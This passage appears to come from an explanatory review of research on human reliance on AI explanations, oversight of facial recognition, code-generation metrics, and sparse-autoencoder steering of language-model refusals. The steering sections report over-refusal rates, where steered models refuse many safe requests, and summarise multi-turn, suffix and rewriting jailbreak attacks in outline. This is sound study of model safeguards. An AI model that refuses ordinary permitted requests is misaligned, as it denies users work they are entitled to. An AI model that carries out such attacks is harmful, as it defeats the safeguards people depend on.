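|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
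| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, although people clicked on them only about a quarter of the time. People relied less on the three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said "yes" about Brazil and then gave population figures that meant "no". A visible sign of a problem, such as these contradictions or the red warning in the fourth apartment experiment, seems to help more than additional detail.

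Explanations can improve results overall even if they make people rely more on wrong answers. They raised accuracy by 11 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. At those rates, they would raise average accuracy for any model that is right more than about 30% of the time, assuming people treated a more accurate model the same way. The case against explanations is strongest where errors are rare but do serious harm, which is also the situation the apartment traps were meant to imitate.

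Newer work has not found a general benefit from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions but did not meaningfully improve accuracy. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at relying on it more when it was right.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a reason why results differ so much between tasks. Its re-analysis of two earlier studies found that explanations helped people detect deceptive text but gave them little new information for judging a text's sentiment. This can't fully explain the apartment results, because the clear model's weights did contain the clue participants needed.

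Many researchers still ask people whether an explanation helped instead of measuring whether it did. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that AI-written explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding for all seven kinds of chart studied. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's doctoral study of research grants had already shown how misleading such ratings can be.

### Human oversight of facial recognition

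In *A Human in the Loop is Not Enough* (2020), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Samadi and colleagues applied the same argument to human oversight of facial recognition systems, which companies often propose as a way to keep the systems fair. The researchers pointed out that there was little evidence that oversight works and some reason to fear that it could make the systems less fair, since people recognise faces of their own race better than those of other races.

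The paper's example is a building where a system admits anyone whose face it matches to a database and refers everyone else to a guard. A realistic experiment would need well-lit database photographs paired with poorer pictures taken at the door, and participants who resemble trained guards. Most available datasets lack such pairs, and most available participants don't resemble trained guards. Small changes to the screen also affected how people behaved in the team's own trials.

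According to Georgia Tech, where Samira Samadi was based, she had expected people in those trials to treat lighter- and darker-skinned faces differently, but got very different results. The team could not tell whether participants were biased or had misunderstood the task, and decided not to publish. That decision is understandable, but it makes such experiments look easier in the published record than they are.

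Later experiments have also cast doubt on human oversight. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people matched faces more accurately with help from a simulated facial recognition system, but never as accurately as the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people normally find easy, and overruled many of its correct decisions. The apartment experiments showed much the same pattern.

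### Programmers' judgements of AI-written code

AI-written code is usually scored by whether it passes a set of tests. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2022), Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh, examined whether this automatic score measures what people value. Code that fails its tests can still save work. In one of their examples, a program that counts even and odd digits failed but needed only a short fix.

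The researchers showed twelve short tasks to each of 49 professional programmers and kept the data from 46. For each task, the programmers compared code from one of five models with a correct human solution. They rated the model's code for accuracy, value as a starting point and the effort needed to fix it. Value correlated more strongly with effort (r = 0.94) than with accuracy (r = 0.87). Programmers rated 75 of the 77 pieces of code that passed the tests at least "somewhat useful", along with 90 of the 213 (42%) that failed.

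The researchers therefore proposed a score that gives failed code partial credit:

$$\text{Combined} = \min(1,\ \text{Pass} + \text{Similarity})$$

Pass is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails. Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is lower the more single-character edits it takes to turn the code into the human solution. The combined score is 1 for code that passes and equals the similarity for code that fails. It had a correlation of 0.70 with programmers' ratings of value, compared with about 0.62 for passing alone.

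The researchers deliberately chose many tasks on which passing the tests and similarity to a correct solution disagreed, so failed code that closely resembled a correct solution was unusually common. The 42% is therefore not the rate at which tests normally fail as a measure of value. The researchers also derived the combined score from the same ratings they used to evaluate it, so it needs a test on new data.

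A more basic weakness is that the programmers only predicted how useful the code would be. They had a correct solution beside it, which a programmer at work would not have, and they never had to finish the task. A follow-up closer to the apartment experiments would give programmers the code and measure how long they take to get it working.

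## Judging a change made inside a language model

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), on which Poursabzi-Sangdeh is the last of ten authors, changes a language model from the inside and measures the effect on its answers. In her experiments with people, she kept the model's predictions fixed and changed what participants saw on a screen. The steering study has no human participants, but it fits her view that researchers should judge a method by its measured effects. As in the apartment-price experiments, a change improved one outcome and worsened another.

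Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but people can often get around this training by disguising a request or spreading it over a long conversation. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals without retraining. They used steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs.

### How the steering works

The main experiments used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with 32 layers. Like other language models, it splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer passes a list of 3,072 numbers for every token to the next layer. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model seems to spread many concepts across the same numbers.

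A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a separate network that rewrites this list in a form that may be easier to interpret. The team's SAE took the activity after the sixth layer and turned it into 24,576 numbers, called SAE features, of which only 32 were active for any one token. Some SAE features correspond to a recognisable concept or behaviour. The SAE learned to rebuild the original activity from the active features, using about two billion tokens of mostly web text.

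Steering then takes four steps at each token:

1. The SAE encodes the layer's activity $x$ as a list of SAE features $z$.
2. The researchers replace the value of one SAE feature, $z_i$, with a fixed number $c$, the clamp value.
3. The SAE decodes the edited list back into ordinary activity.
4. The researchers add back the reconstruction error, the part of $x$ that the SAE had failed to reproduce, and pass the result to the next layer.

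The decoder works by adding up one fixed direction for each active SAE feature, multiplied by that SAE feature's value. Everything except the edited SAE feature therefore cancels out, and the four steps reduce to a single push:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the edited SAE feature's direction. Clamping the feature to 12 adds 9 if its value was 3, and 12 if it was 0. The change is largest where the model showed no sign of the behaviour, such as halfway through a maths problem.

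To find SAE features that control refusal, O'Brien and colleagues gave Phi-3 Mini one plainly dangerous request and found 52 SAE features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one at 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many written to mislead a model. Only 13 of the 52 raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts above its normal level. Being active during a refusal was thus a poor sign that an SAE feature could cause one, so the researchers had to test each. They chose feature 22373, which had the largest effect.

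### More refusals and more wrong answers

The next table gives the main results for Phi-3 Mini. XSTest is another set of safe and unsafe prompts, including harmless questions with alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. In the multi-turn attacks, a second language model prompted Phi-3 Mini for up to ten turns, moving gradually from innocent questions towards a harmful one.

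| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Clamp value 10 | Clamp value 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, WildGuard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |
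| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |

Steering made the model refuse more unsafe requests, but it also increased over-refusal, which is refusing a request that is safe to answer. At a clamp value of 10, refusals rose by 32 percentage points for unsafe prompts and 35 for safe ones. Most people's requests are safe, so most of the added refusals would be mistaken. If 100 out of 10,000 requests were unsafe, steering at these rates would stop 32 more of them and refuse more than 3,400 additional safe ones. Ordinary users would probably see fewer mistaken refusals than this, because many of WildGuard's safe prompts are written to look suspicious.

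The loss of accuracy surprised the researchers more. The steered model gave more wrong answers in every broad category of MMLU, including harmless subjects such as maths, but they found no case of it refusing a benchmark question. At a clamp value of 12, its score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and it picked answer C far more often than any other. Running the SAE without clamping anything barely changed the scores (66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K), so the clamping caused the loss.

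A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, seems to do better than steering in several respects. The researchers used one to instruct the model to act responsibly and to stop cooperating with users who kept pressing. This cut successful multi-turn attacks to 29% with almost no loss of accuracy, though it caused more over-refusal on XSTest than steering did.

However, the 29% is doubtful, because in an appendix O'Brien and colleagues report a success rate of 71% for what appears to be the same model with the same system prompt. They attribute the gap to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge. If 71% is closer to the truth, steering protected the model from these attacks much better than the prompt did. It is therefore unclear which method protects better, but the prompt's advantage on MMLU and GSM8K is large and does not depend on a judge.

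How harmful steering appears also depends on which SAE feature is chosen. Clamping a gentler feature, number 20528, at 12 raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts to 79%, with 19% of safe prompts refused and 77% accuracy on GSM8K. One automated attack adds a machine-optimised string of text to a request. Clamping both SAE features at only 4 cut its success rate from 54% to 13%, while MMLU accuracy fell by three points and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. In another automated attack, a language model keeps rewriting the request. Clamping number 22373 at 4 lowered that attack's success rate only from 91% to 87%.

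### Looking for the cause

One possible explanation is that refusal is linked to a model's other abilities, so making a model safer always makes it less competent. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by steering an SAE feature with no obvious link to safety, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. Accuracy fell at least as much as it had when they steered the refusal feature, and sometimes more. The steered model discussed Kant's idea of the self when asked how to cancel a mobile subscription, and it credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

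The problem is therefore unlikely to be specific to refusal. But both features came from the same SAE, the same layer and the same refusal, so the test can't show whether the flaw is in SAE steering generally or only in this set-up.

The researchers therefore repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. At a clamp value of 2.5, refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% and refusals of safe ones from 3% to 12%. MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59% and GSM8K from 79% to 61%. (The paper's main table also prints the GSM8K score, 60.65%, as the rate of over-refusal on XSTest. The appendix gives that rate as 8%, the same as without steering.)

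The trade-off also appears in Llama, but it depends heavily on steering strength. At a clamp value of 1.5, the model refused 73% of unsafe prompts and 7% of safe ones, MMLU accuracy fell by only about two points, and GSM8K accuracy was slightly higher than without steering. At a clamp value of 3, GSM8K accuracy fell to 7%. A developer could gain some safety from light steering with little loss of accuracy, but a small error in the clamp value could ruin the model's arithmetic.

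None of this explains why the damage occurs. O'Brien and colleagues describe their findings as purely observational, and they note that they used a fairly small SAE, whose features may each cover several things at once. They also chose the sixth layer because the SAE reproduced that layer's activity best, but another layer might be better for steering.

### Steering only when a prompt looks unsafe

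If steering harms answers to safe prompts, one remedy is to steer only on unsafe ones. In a first trial, a separate language model classified each prompt, and the researchers clamped SAE feature 22373 at 12 only when the classifier labeled the prompt unsafe. Phi-3 Mini then refused 85.9% of unsafe WildGuard prompts and 9.1% of safe ones. It scored 66.2% on MMLU and 84.7% on GSM8K, so steering selectively kept most of the benefit and avoided nearly all the harm.

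The test favoured conditional steering, because the makers of WildGuard built the classifier and trained it on similar prompts. An attacker who can fool the classifier also escapes the steering. More importantly, a company with a good classifier could block every prompt it flags. That would stop at least as many unsafe requests as steering does, but it would also block any safe prompt the classifier got wrong. The paper does not compare blocking with steering. Conditional steering looks most useful, as the researchers suggest, for borderline prompts, where an outright block would be too crude.

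### SAE steering since 2024

Later work has confirmed that SAE steering is a weak way to control a model compared with asking it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a dozen methods on 500 concepts, using two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. The task was to make a model work a given concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

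$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Under this rule, a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for forcing in the concept if the answer no longer addresses the instruction. Prompting averaged 0.894, LoRA (a form of retraining that takes little compute) 0.615, and SAEs only 0.165. With every steering method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions, much as stronger clamping had hurt Phi-3 Mini.

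Part of the weakness came from steering the wrong SAE features. Researchers usually label an SAE feature by looking at the text that activates it, but Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that this text is a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output. They amplified each SAE feature on a neutral opening phrase and checked whether the model became more likely to produce the words associated with that feature. Keeping only the features that passed raised the score at one layer of the larger Gemma model from 0.29 to 0.55, close to LoRA's 0.60 but far below prompting's 1.08.

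Arad and colleagues also found that SAE features in the first half of a model mostly detect patterns in the input and have little direct effect on the output. The refusal study steered at layer 6 of 32, which may have been too early. This is only a possibility, because SAE feature 22373 changed the output, and a test that looks for particular words could easily miss a behaviour such as refusing.

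How understandable an SAE seems is also an unreliable guide to how useful it is for steering a model. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026) reports a weak association between the two (a rank correlation of about 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). The association disappeared among the SAE features that changed the model's next word most.

Better selection of SAE features has continued to improve steering. *From Input to Output* (2026) considers both what activates an SAE feature and what the feature changes. Its method scored 30.5% higher than the filter from Arad and colleagues on a measure that combines steering quality with the share of features kept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled SAE features with the tags that people put on posts in online question-and-answer forums, and tuned the clamp value separately for each. Their steering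 came close to LoRA, but their labels were simpler than those in *AxBench*. Prompting also improved with these labels and still did better than steering. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of controlled "damage" and consider it more useful for research than in products.

### Predicting and reducing side effects

The trade-off in refusal has reappeared in newer models, where stronger steering can reduce safety as well as usefulness. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two Qwen3 models refused more safe requests as steering increased, with the larger one reaching about 52% on XSTest. Refusals of unsafe requests rose at first and then fell almost to zero, apparently because the steering had disrupted the model too badly.

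Until recently, researchers could discover side effects only by steering and then measuring. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, cites the refusal study as a reason to look for warning signs beforehand. The idea follows from the arithmetic of steering. If a later part of the model responds to activity in some direction $g_j$, then a push of size $\alpha$ along $d_i$ changes that part by roughly

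$$\Delta_j \approx \alpha\, g_j \cdot d_i$$

The product is zero when the two directions are at right angles and grows as they line up. Steering an SAE feature whose direction lies close to many others should therefore disturb more of the model.

Duan steered 300 SAE features in each of four models and measured how consistent the effect was across texts and how far it spread to other SAE features. Simple statistics gathered in advance, such as how crowded a feature's direction is, predicted both outcomes better than how often or how strongly the feature was active. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering the features that looked cleanest beforehand caused about a quarter less spread than steering those that looked worst (0.209 against 0.281 per unit of effect, p = 0.00013).

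The benefit varied considerably between models. Llama's cleaner SAE features were not significantly more consistent, while in the small model Pythia-70M, consistency improved but spread did not. The best warning sign also differed between models, so a developer would have to recalibrate the method for each one. Duan steered only the last token of short texts and counted disturbed SAE features, which does not show that a steered model would keep its score on a maths test.

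Others have tried to make the model itself easier to steer. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced one component of a model with a sparse substitute, trained to preserve the model's normal responses to harmful requests even under steering. They then steered models towards accepting correction from people, which can also weaken refusals. With one steering method on Gemma-3-4B, 14% of harmful requests succeeded with the substitute and 42% without it, on test sets not used in training. However, the substitute has to be trained to protect particular behaviour, and the damage to Phi-3 Mini appeared in subjects that nobody had thought to protect.

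The closest successor to the refusal study is *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tests refusals on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. It strengthens SAE features linked to refusal while switching off those that support the harmful answer the model has begun to write. An optional gate applies the steering only to prompts that look risky, as O'Brien and colleagues had proposed, and this minimized the side effects on general ability. Ding and colleagues also found that some earlier methods had seemed safe only because the steered model produced broken text. Someone counting only harmful answers would have scored that text as a success, which is a good reason to also count proper refusals and correct answers to ordinary questions.
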